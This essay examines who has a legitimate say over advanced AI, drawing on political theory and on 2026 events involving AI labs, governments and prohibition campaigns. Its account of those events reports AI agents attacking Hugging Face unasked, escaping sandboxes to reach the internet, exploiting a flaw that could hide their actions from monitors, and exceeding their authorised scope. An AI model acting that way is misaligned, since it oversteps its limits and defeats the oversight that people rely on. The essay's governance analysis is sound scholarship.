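# Who should have a say in humanity's long-run path with advanced AI, and how such decisions could be made legitimately

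## What is to be decided, and what makes a decision legitimate

Superintelligence usually means AI that would far exceed the best humans at almost all cognitive tasks. No company has built one, but leaders of the major AI laboratories expect one within years, according to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026). It might cure diseases that kill millions, but it might also give one company or government lasting power over everyone else, and some researchers think it could end in human extinction. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) observes that a small number of decision-makers typically settle the consequential design choices in AI, even though these choices affect society broadly. Whether those few have any right to do so is a question about legitimacy, which political philosophers have studied for centuries,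 mostly in relation to states and laws.

### Five decisions

Someone who wants AI to be "democratic" may have any of five decisions in mind, and an answer to one leaves the others open.

The most basic decision is whether to build superintelligence at all. Bachmann and colleagues list authorisation as the earliest point at which the public could have a say in the development of any AI system, before anyone collects data or picks a design. A society that decides against building superintelligence can change its mind later, but a society that builds it can do so only while it can still switch the system off. Rost notes that researchers don't yet know whether developers can make a system accept shutdown when it is capable enough to resist.

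How fast to go is a separate question, since two people who both want superintelligence may disagree by decades about when to build it. Companies and governments can speed up and slow down repeatedly, but some effects of the pace they choose are irreversible. Patients can die before a cure arrives, and nobody can go back and do the safety testing that a fast schedule left out.

Another question is who controls the system, whether a company, a state, a group of states, or some public body. In a democracy, control is reversible because voters and courts can remove people from office. But that may depend on conditions that AI could change. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, the essayist Masley worries that AI could erode the economic interdependence that gives powerful people a reason to respect ordinary voters. Whoever held control at that point might keep it. This is usually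 called lock-in, a state of affairs that becomes practically impossible to change.

Companies have consulted the public most often about which values the system should follow. This decision is reversible today because a company can retrain or replace a model, but it would stop being reversible if the system could prevent its own modification. Bachmann and colleagues distinguish alignment (fitting a system's behaviour to human aims) from what they call collective control, which also covers who takes part, at which stage, and over which design choices. A company could follow the public's wishes about a model's values exactly and still decide alone whether the model should exist.

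The last decisions concern the long-run future: how many people will live, whether they will settle other planets, and whether biological humans will continue at all. Some of these decisions would stay open to revision for centuries, but extinction would be permanent.

Masley's essay illustrates why the separation matters. He thinks citizens are entitled to stop AI developers from imposing existential risks on them. He also objects strongly to letting a majority dictate the values of AI models or forbid a product that a quarter of the population likes. He compares this to a town, 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, voting on whether the Muslims may build a mosque. These views are consistent because he wants majorities to have power over one decision and limits on their power over another.

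### Two senses of legitimacy

A body or procedure has sociological legitimacy when people accept that it is entitled to decide, whether or not it is. The German sociologist Max Weber used the word in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) summarises his view as being that a regime is legitimate when people believe in it, whether out of tradition, faith in a leader or trust in its legality. A body or procedure has normative legitimacy when it has the right to make decisions that others have reason to accept.

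Widespread acceptance does not give an institution the right to rule. Nineteenth-century parliaments made laws that deeply affected women's interests but gave women no say in them, as Miller (2020) points out in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*. Most people nonetheless obeyed these parliaments and took their right to legislate for granted. Similarly, a poll in which most people trusted an AI company would not give that company the right to decide humanity's long-run path.

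Acceptance still matters in practice. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that an arrangement coordinates people only while they accept it, and that once they stop, they resist it, get around it or leave. A worldwide limit on training AI systems would depend on acceptance more than most rules do, because there is no world government to enforce it.

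Legitimacy is weaker than justice, at least according to the American philosopher John Rawls, who held that an institution can be legitimate but unjust. A fair procedure can therefore produce a bad decision that people still have reason to accept. This is tolerable for ordinary laws, since a later parliament can repeal them, but much less clearly so for a decision that leaves nobody able to repeal anything.

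### Where the right to decide could come from

John Locke held in the seventeenth century that nobody can come under another's political power without consenting to it. David Hume replied that almost all actual states began in violence. Immanuel Kant required only hypothetical consent, so a law passes his test if everyone *could* have consented to it. The contemporary philosopher John Simmons objects that hypothetical consent shows only that having a state is morally defensible, and that a particular state needs the actual consent of the people it claims to rule. The argument that nobody may impose a risk of extinction on humanity without asking is based on consent, but requiring actual consent would give each of some eight billion people a veto over building superintelligence. A person with a fatal illness who hopes superintelligence will provide a cure could likewise complain that she never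 consented to a ban.

Equal participation is less demanding. Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought that laws bind citizens who have taken an active part in making them, and that the losers of a properly conducted vote would see that they had misjudged the common good. The claim about losers is hard to believe when the vote is close. Modern writers more often say that people disagree too deeply to share any standard for judging outcomes, so they can appeal only to a fair procedure. David Estlund objects that tossing a coin is also fair. Thomas Christiano answers with a principle he calls public equality, which requires institutions to treat people as equals in a way they can recognise. He thinks only democracy does this; a coin toss gives no weight to anyone's judgment. Rost doubts that the condition could hold under a superintelligent authority, because citizens might be unable to tell whether it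 was treating them as equals even if it was.

Rawls held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as reasonable and rational people, can endorse. On his view, officials must justify decisions on fundamental matters with reasons that people of different faiths and philosophies can share. A government that licensed superintelligence because it regarded machines as humanity's destined successors would fail this test, but one that appealed to public health might pass. Reasonable people disagree about how much risk is acceptable and how much the distant future counts, so few decisions qualify unless "reasonable" is defined very narrowly. Some of Rawls's successors settle for convergence, in which people support the same decision for different reasons. For example, a trade unionist worried about jobs and a researcher worried about extinction could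 both endorse slower AI development.

For Jürgen Habermas, the justification has to come from an actual discussion among free and equal citizens, who can also expect its results to be of reasonable quality. Rost treats Rawls's standard as a test of content and Habermas's as a test of process. A company that published excellent reasons for its plans might satisfy Rawls but would not satisfy Habermas, because nobody outside the company took part in reaching them.

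Hélène Landemore defends deliberation as a way to find better answers. She draws on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page to argue that a group with diverse perspectives can outperform a less diverse group of experts. An older argument, the Condorcet jury theorem, concerns votes between two options, one of which is correct. If three voters are each right 60% of the time, independently of one another, the majority is right 64.8% of the time; with 101 such voters, the figure is about 98%. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, a large electorate will almost certainly be wrong. On a question without precedent, such as whether superintelligence would be safe, we have no record from which to judge which case applies. Cristina Lafont objects to such arguments for a different reason. If democracy is only a way of finding correct answers, she argues, citizens ought to defer as soon as somebody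 else has found them.

A decision may also be legitimate because it produces good results. Jeremy Bentham judged laws by their contribution to happiness. In Joseph Raz's subtler version, an authority is legitimate if people who follow its directives act better on the reasons they already have than they would by using their own judgment. Rawls and Jeremy Waldron object that total benefit does not justify a decision to those who lose by it. Estlund adds that knowing better than others does not give anyone authority over them.

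The idea that good results can make a decision legitimate is most appealing in emergencies. Ross Mittiga and Fabienne Peter ask whether an undemocratic decision could be legitimate when the threat to life is enormous, the evidence on what to do is robust, and the democratic process is failing. A government that banned superintelligence by decree, or a company that hurried to build it before a less careful rival, could claim legitimacy on these grounds. At present neither would have robust enough evidence, since specialists disagree about how large the danger is and which policy would reduce it.

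### Who "everyone" is

Most of these theories refer to "citizens" or "all" and assume we know who they are. Frederick Whelan named this difficulty the boundary problem in 1983. A group cannot vote on who belongs to it without first settling who may vote on that question, and settling this by a vote would require another electorate, and so on without end. Shapiro and Hacker-Cordón write that majority rule always presupposes an answer to the question "majority of whom?" Whelan concluded that democratic theory cannot resolve disputes over boundaries and that its claims should be more modest.

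Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, thinks this conclusion confuses democracy as a practical method of making decisions, which indeed cannot choose its own electorate, with democracy as an ideal about the just distribution of influence. Such an ideal can help us judge electorates that came about in some other way. He imagines a referendum in the United States on where to test a nuclear weapon. The fallout will kill people in either Nevada or Mexico, depending on the site, and the voters choose Mexico. If existing borders settled who should vote, nothing about this referendum would be undemocratic.

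According to Arrhenius, the vote went wrong because it left out the people it would harm. This objection applies the all-affected principle, under which everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the principle to a maxim of Roman law, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". They trace its modern use to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who stated it in 1970 for the decisions of governments, and note that many of its current defenders extend it to companies and even to individuals.

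The scope of the all-affected principle depends on what counts as affecting someone. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask whether a decision must actually, probably or only possibly affect a person's interests, and whether all interests count or only significant ones. Robert Goodin argued in 2007 for the widest reading, under which everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on any decision that might affect them. He reasoned that the electorate cannot be limited to the people a decision actually affects, because who is affected depends on what the voters choose, which in turn depends on who the voters are. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that this is the only coherent reading but argues that it defeats the principle, because a principle that includes nearly everyone no longer draws boundaries. Mark Warren's narrower version,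 in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, counts only essential interests in self-development and self-determination.

Miller raises a more fundamental objection, that having an interest in a decision normally gives a person a claim to due consideration, not a claim to take part. Candidates for a job, for example, have a great deal at stake in the choice and can demand that the selection committee consider them fairly, but nobody thinks they should sit on it.

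As a partial answer, he prefers the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to everyone who must obey a decision. Laws backed by force shape a person's whole life, and a vote gives some protection against domination by those who make them. Goodin replied in 2016 that this principle spreads almost as widely as its rival, because states now criminalise terrorism and drug trafficking wherever they occur, which makes nearly everyone subject to the laws of many states. Miller answers that a foreign law few people have heard of does not shape their lives in the relevant way. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) suggest treating subjection as one case of being affected.

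Miller also thinks the debate has been too narrow. Besides the constituency (who decides), it should consider the domain (where and to whom the decision applies) and the scope (which issues the body may decide). Oxford City Council can decide about rubbish collection but not about health services, and this limit does not disrespect Oxford's voters. Masley's mosque is a problem of scope, so letting more people vote in that town would not solve it.

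### A company about to train a superintelligence

Suppose a company has the chips, staff and money to train a superintelligence in one country, and its board is about to decide whether to do it. Fung and Gray begin with a close parallel from Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. The climate improves in some places and worsens in others. The state government does not care, and the federal government does not notice. People in the countries where the climate worsens have no democratic way to stop him, and one country sends soldiers.

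The all-affected principle gives everyone alive a claim to a say in the board's decision. The all-subjected principle gives a say to those who have to obey a decision. Nobody outside the company has to obey the board's vote, but people do have to obey the national law that permits or forbids the training, so the constituency is the adults who live in that country. That includes resident foreigners, whom most states keep out of national elections, but excludes foreigners abroad, who are most of humanity.

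The timing makes this exclusion worse. If the system, or the company using it, later came to govern people in other countries, they would be fully subject to it and would then qualify for a say. Before training begins, their subjection is only hypothetical, and Miller sets hypothetical subjection aside. They would therefore gain a claim to take part only after the decision to build had been made, which seems a strong reason to prefer the all-affected principle for that decision.

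Miller could reply that foreigners are owed consideration, not votes. Consideration is enough in the case of the selection committee because its members have, or should have, no stake of their own in who gets the job. But a company that expects to make a fortune from superintelligence does have a stake in the decision, as does a government that fears a rival will build it first. Influence can also take weaker forms than a vote. Fung and Gray mention a right to speak before the deciding body and a legal duty on decision-makers to review the effects on others.

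The all-affected principle includes children, who have more of their lives at stake than their parents do. Dahl's wording of the all-subjected principle covers "all adults", which excludes children even though they must also obey the law. Children are usually excluded for lack of political competence, and Arrhenius treats competence as a separate boundary problem.

People who are not yet born could take part only through proxies, and their claim to a say depends heavily on whether it belongs to those actually affected or those possibly affected. If training the system led to extinction, there would be no future people for it to affect, so on the "actually affected" reading none of them would have a claim, even though extinction would deprive them of everything. The "possibly affected" reading avoids this problem but gives a say to people who may never exist. The unborn are not yet subject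 to any law, though they would grow up under whatever order the decision produced.

The superintelligence would be in a similar position, since it does not exist when the board votes. AI systems that do exist would count as affected if they have interests, but nobody has a reliable test for that. They are certainly subject to their developers' control, more completely than any citizen is to a state's. But Miller would enfranchise those who are subjected in order to protect their personal autonomy, so under either principle, whether AI systems should have political rights depends on whether they have interests.

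Fung and Gray suggest that the natural reading of the all-affected principle gives each person a say in proportion to what they have at stake. Where the danger is extinction, everyone stands to lose their life, so proportional influence comes fairly close to one person, one vote. But when the decision is about who controls the system or who shares in the profits, proportional influence would give some people more say than others.

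### How the same votes can give different results

Even after people agree on who gets to vote, they need a rule for turning many views into one decision. Social choice theory is the formal study of such rules. Suppose 100 voters rank three options as follows.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Build now | Build slowly | Prohibit |
| 35 | Prohibit | Build slowly | Build now |
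| 25 | Build slowly | Prohibit | Build now |

The same votes can produce three different winners under three reasonable rules. If the option with the most first choices wins, building now wins with 40 votes. If the option with the fewest first choices is eliminated and the top two go to a run-off, the 25 voters who wanted to build slowly switch to prohibition, their second choice, and it wins by 60 to 40. If voters compare the options in pairs, building slowly wins, beating building now by 60 to 40 and prohibition by 65 to 35.

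Comparing options in pairs looks like the best of the three methods, but it can fail to produce a winner. Suppose the 35 prohibitionists prefer building now to building slowly, perhaps because they expect a slow project to end in a government monopoly. Building now then beats building slowly by 75 to 25, building slowly still beats prohibition by 65 to 35, and prohibition still beats building now by 60 to 40, so every option loses to one of the others.

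The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking while meeting three conditions. The rule must respect unanimous preferences, rank any two options only by how voters rank those two, and give no single voter the power to dictate the result. Whoever chooses the rule, or decides which options appear on the ballot, therefore has a good deal of power over the result. Voting is still not arbitrary. In both versions of the example, a majority prefers prohibition to building now, and any defensible account of these voters' views has to include that fact.

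### Four questions for any procedure

The procedures actually used to decide about advanced AI range from board meetings to citizens' assemblies to votes at the United Nations, and four questions show how they differ.

Who is included? The answer has to cover those who can speak, those who can vote, and those whom others represent.

The process that turns views into a decision includes the voting rule, the choice of options, and any stage at which staff or experts summarise what participants said.

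Rost cites Han's classification of AI governance by whether the process is democratic and whether its results are binding. Han finds the most pressing problems where authority binds people without any democratic process. A public consultation that a company may ignore has the opposite weakness, since it gives the public a say but doesn't bind the company.

It matters whether a decision can be reversed, and by whom. Rost's standard for a governing AI is also useful more generally. Shutdown must be technically possible, identifiable human institutions must have the authority to order it, and those institutions must have the abilities needed to use that authority.

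## Who set the pace of AI development in 2026

Executives at a few American companies mostly decided how fast to develop AI in 2026. Some said openly that the pace was too fast and that they could not slow it alone. President Trump refused to slow development, and legislation in Congress largely stalled, as Stanton reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026).

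### A withdrawn pledge and a petition

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began 2026 with a written promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February it rewrote the policy containing this promise. Semafor reported that under the new version Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Nobody outside the company could hold it to the original wording, because the promise was voluntary and Anthropic could amend it at will.

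By July, many people in the industry thought that AI might soon need to slow down but that no single lab could realistically do so alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 28 July, 1,134 employees of the leading companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as The Next Web reported in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They wanted the means to slow down if that became necessary, not an immediate slowdown.

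The signatories included senior leaders as well as junior staff. Fortune (2026) named Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The blogger thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Some of these leaders could have slowed their own companies immediately, but they wanted the government involved because they could not slow their competitors.

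### Amodei's plan and the replies

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly, for two reasons. First, AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. He feared that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

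Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step. Some forms of the second were "legally challenging", he wrote, and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

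Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing and made the same pledge about evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI posted "Dario is right." Neither endorsed the whole plan, Outlook India noted in *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. The two governments that could have made a slowdown binding were less receptive. Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

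### The companies slow themselves down

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It had already suspended some training for two weeks in August. During the September pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

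The public heard about the resumption on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. A day earlier, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI itself therefore decided that its systems were unsafe, what would make them safe, and that it had done enough.

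The company also shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A company that withholds a model from the public can still use it internally, where it might help to build a successor.

Anthropic went further in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause on AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but announced several restraints on his own company. It had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would also wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on future models, except for safety work. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could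 extend.

Anthropic's six-week delay complicates the claim that no lab can slow down alone, but it also shows how little one lab's restraint affects the overall pace. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account on a partisan site. The same article reports that Anthropic released two powerful models of its own on 9 November, and that its share prospectus had presented a delay of more than a month as a way to protect the new model from theft. Critics suspected Anthropic of presenting a missed schedule as a sacrifice. Outsiders can't easily tell whether they were right, but the answer makes little difference to legitimacy, because either way Anthropic alone chose the length of the delay and will decide in January whether to extend it.

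Embedded evaluators were meant to give outsiders some way to check on the labs. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, six METR researchers have had access similar to that of Anthropic's employees since mid-October. But thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs have not delivered the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

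*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026, with Audrey Tang) proposes a global citizens' assembly on the pace of AI development. The essay argues that a lab's rivals have no reason to trust evaluators whom the lab engages and who judge it by thresholds it set. Giving these evaluators complete access would not solve this problem.

### The White House accord

The US government began to take a larger role in June, when Trump issued an executive order on reviewing frontier models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed it. An OpenAI executive said at the time that safety frameworks should develop "through democratic institutions".

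On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists several others who attended without signing, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the accord. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking. An internal team would check that the monitoring worked, an external auditor or evaluator would assess it independently, and a committee of the company's board would receive the reports and make sure any problems were fixed. The company hires the external auditor or evaluator,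 the other three layers are internal, and none of the four limits how fast the company may develop AI.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". But it has no legal force, and a constitution usually lets someone other than the people in power enforce limits on them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would audit the auditors. The question is fair, though her firm sells such assessments, so she has an interest in stricter rules for them.

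US officials met the accord's signatories on 3 December and set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have their board committees meet by the same day. Missing these deadlines may embarrass a company but would not break the law.

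### Washington and Beijing

When Trump hosted the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a hotline for reporting incidents. Either side can withdraw. In his November essay, Amodei credits the White House with steps to establish the hotline and encourage further cooperation, but not with any limit on development. The hotline could still be very useful in an emergency, for instance if one country's AI agents attacked the other's computers and the government of the first country needed to explain quickly that it had not ordered the attack.

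| Decision | Who was in the room | Who could object | Who could reverse it | Did it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause (February) | Anthropic | Staff and critics, without a vote | Anthropic | No outside party |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter (July) | Lab employees, some very senior | Anyone, in public | Each signatory, by withdrawing | No |
| Pledges to admit evaluators (September) | Anthropic and OpenAI | Anyone, in public | Each company | No |
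| OpenAI pauses training (August and September) | OpenAI | Outside evaluators, in published reports | OpenAI | Only its own staff |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | OpenAI | Would-be customers, without a vote | OpenAI | Only its own staff |
| White House accord (September) | Trump and six signatories, with other executives present | Anyone, in public | Any signatory, by withdrawing | Not legally |
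| US–China dialogue and hotline (September) | The two governments | Other states, by diplomatic protest | Either government | It sets no limit on development |
| Anthropic delays its next model (November) | Anthropic | Shareholders and critics | Anthropic | Only its own staff |

Outsiders could complain about every decision in the table but could not overturn any of them.

### What elected legislatures have decided

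The European Parliament and the governments of the EU's member states adopted the AI Act in 2024. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as Claude and GPT, which can perform many different tasks. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, require its developer to reduce a serious risk, and have the model withdrawn from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. These rules apply to American companies that offer their models in Europe, and a company cannot exempt itself by changing its own policy.

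The Act does not, however, limit how capable a model may be or how soon one may follow another. Its duties apply mainly to models that companies put on the European market. A model that a California laboratory used only to build its successor might therefore not be covered, although this use worries Amodei most.

American states have focused on disclosure and checking. California and New York require frontier developers to publish summaries of their tests and a framework for evaluating catastrophic risks, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Illinois has a law on independent audits. Requiring audits by law addresses one weakness of the accord, because a company cannot lawfully abandon them when they become inconvenient. But an auditor can only check whether a company has met a standard that somebody else has to set. Thezvi observes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework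 to comply with California's law and kept its own policy alongside it. He takes this as a sign that a company can satisfy the law with one document and run itself by another.

Congress could go further by passing Amodei's proposed law. It would require risk assessments before companies train or internally deploy advanced models, and would let the government block unsafe ones, according to *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026). It would also set safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing. With the 60- to 90-day wait, elected politicians would set part of the pace directly. Democrats take control of both chambers in January and have promised to act, but Trump can veto what they pass.

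Critics find it suspicious that the head of a leading lab is drafting the rules. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that large firms can afford the lawyers such rules require and would use the rules to shut out smaller competitors. The first draft of a law can shape the final version, but Congress can rewrite it. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders already have a rival bill that would ban superintelligence.

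### Are existing institutions good enough?

A reader could find nothing illegitimate in this record, because companies worked on their own products, an elected president declined to interfere, and legislatures passed the laws they could agree on.

The companies own their models, and people don't normally need permission to work faster or slower on something they own. This argument is a good defence of restraint. A patient waiting for a cure may be worse off because Anthropic delayed a model by six weeks, but she had no right to that model. The argument is a much weaker defence of speed, because owning something doesn't give anyone the right to endanger others with it. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about activity linked to its agents that those organisations had not authorised.

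A better argument is that Trump won an election, and Americans who dislike his policy can vote against his party. Large numbers did so in November, and according to Stanton they sent a message that they were "unhappy about AI". For Americans this is a fairly good answer, because elections give each of them an equal vote and the chance to reverse a policy later, which is more than any company consultation offers. But voters choose between parties on dozens of issues at once, so we can infer little from a victory about what they want on AI. Congress in 2026 also looks more like a legislature that never got round to deciding than one that decided to leave AI to companies.

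People inside the labs know far more about AI than voters do. This is a reason to listen to them, and defenders of the present arrangement can also cite it. But more than a thousand of these people used their expertise to ask the government for help. They also have a stake in the answer, because their employers make money from being ahead. Amodei himself wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Much of the disagreement is also not technical. A researcher can estimate how likely a model is to escape control, but that estimate doesn't determine how much risk the public should have to accept in exchange for faster medical progress.

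The last argument is that political institutions are too slow. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. No parliament could have organised OpenAI's eleven-day pause in time to be useful. Emergencies call for someone who can act within hours, and that person will usually work at the company. But a legislature can set thresholds in advance and give an agency the power to apply them, as governments do with medicines and aircraft, instead of deciding each case itself. The argument is also partly circular, because consultation is too slow only at the current pace of development, which is what people want to be consulted about. Amodei makes a similar point when he says that slowing down would give society more time for public deliberation.

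These arguments offer little to people outside the country and the company that make the decisions. If a swarm of agents took over much of the internet, hospitals in Lagos and Chicago would both suffer, but only the patients in Chicago could vote against the government that had allowed it. The accord's signatories wrote that their controls were critical to "a safe future for everyone", yet they gave nobody abroad a way to question whether the controls work. Europeans have some influence because companies want to sell to them, but most countries' markets are too small to give them that influence.

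Miller holds that foreigners are owed only consideration. The present arrangement falls short even of that, because nobody in it has a duty to consider them. The Toda Peace Institute suggests giving the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks a central role in setting testing and reporting standards, and involving the United Nations.

Amodei's serious worry about wider participation is that an authoritarian government might use a slowdown to overtake the democracies. His September essay combined pacing with restrictions on advanced chips going to China and stronger protection against model theft, as The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. This worry is a reason not to give every government a veto, but it doesn't justify withholding all information from the others. The United States could require its companies to report incidents to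 any government whose hospitals or power stations were affected, and to publish how they responded, without revealing anything that would help a rival build a model. The hotline offers something like this to China, presumably because China is a competitor and not because its people are in more danger than anyone else's.

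## The call to prohibit superintelligence until the public agrees

No company in 2026 made its plans for superintelligence depend on the public's agreement. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the plan has "strong public buy-in".

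The buy-in condition goes further than ordinary safety regulation. Regulators approve a drug when trials show that it works and is safe enough, without asking whether the public wants it. Under the Statement, superintelligence would remain illegal if most people didn't want it, even after scientists agreed that it was safe. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, calls the Statement "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That fairly describes the safety condition but leaves out the buy-in condition.

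The Statement's page describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. The launch announcement, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), uses "most" instead of "essentially all". A system could meet the "most" definition years before it met the stricter one, so a law would have to choose between them.

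### Who signed, and what followed

The signatories have little in common politically. They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope, and Prince Harry. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, counted more than 1,000 at the launch. By November 2025 the number had passed 50,000, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. A list of open letters on the Future of Life Institute website gives 134,015. When the Statement's own page showed 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them had come through a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

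Two earlier open letters help explain the wording. In March 2023, FLI called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei signed it, but it committed them to no specific action. As thezvi observes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the new Statement falls between the two. It names a policy but would leave today's AI products alone.

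British peers took up the idea within three months. On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, called superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity" as he opened a debate on keeping advanced AI controllable, as Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026) records. On 29 January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, of the governing Labour party, asked what plans ministers had to propose an international moratorium. He thanked ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban, for its support, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026). The Bishop of Hereford urged the government to back a moratorium, as Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Hereford speaks in debate on establishing moratorium on super-intelligent AI* (2026) reports.

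The government declined. A minister told the House that Britain could best protect itself by becoming a global leader in developing and deploying AI (Hersey, *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, 2026). Five days later another minister, Lord Leong, acknowledged that some experts expect AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 3rd February 2026*, 2026). The peers who argued for public consent are unelected, and short debates of this kind end without a vote.

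Elected politicians took up the call in the autumn. On 8 September the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in Britain and require the government to seek a worldwide ban, according to ControlAI's Miotti in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. Miotti calls it the first such bill in the world. It is unlikely to pass unless ministers change their minds. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in Washington, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced their bill, and Representative Yassamin Ansari said that action, including a ban, could not wait until 2027.

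Heads of government have been more cautious about calling for a prohibition. More than 20 of them, including the prime ministers of Canada, Australia and Singapore, signed a joint statement in September that asked for mandatory testing and independent evaluation. It also asked UN members to explore an international institution that would set standards. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* lists no prohibition among the measures.

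### What 2,000 Americans told the pollsters

The signatures show that opposition to superintelligence crosses party lines, but they do not measure public opinion because signers are self-selected. FLI therefore released a poll alongside the Statement. The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, contacting them by text message and through a survey panel.

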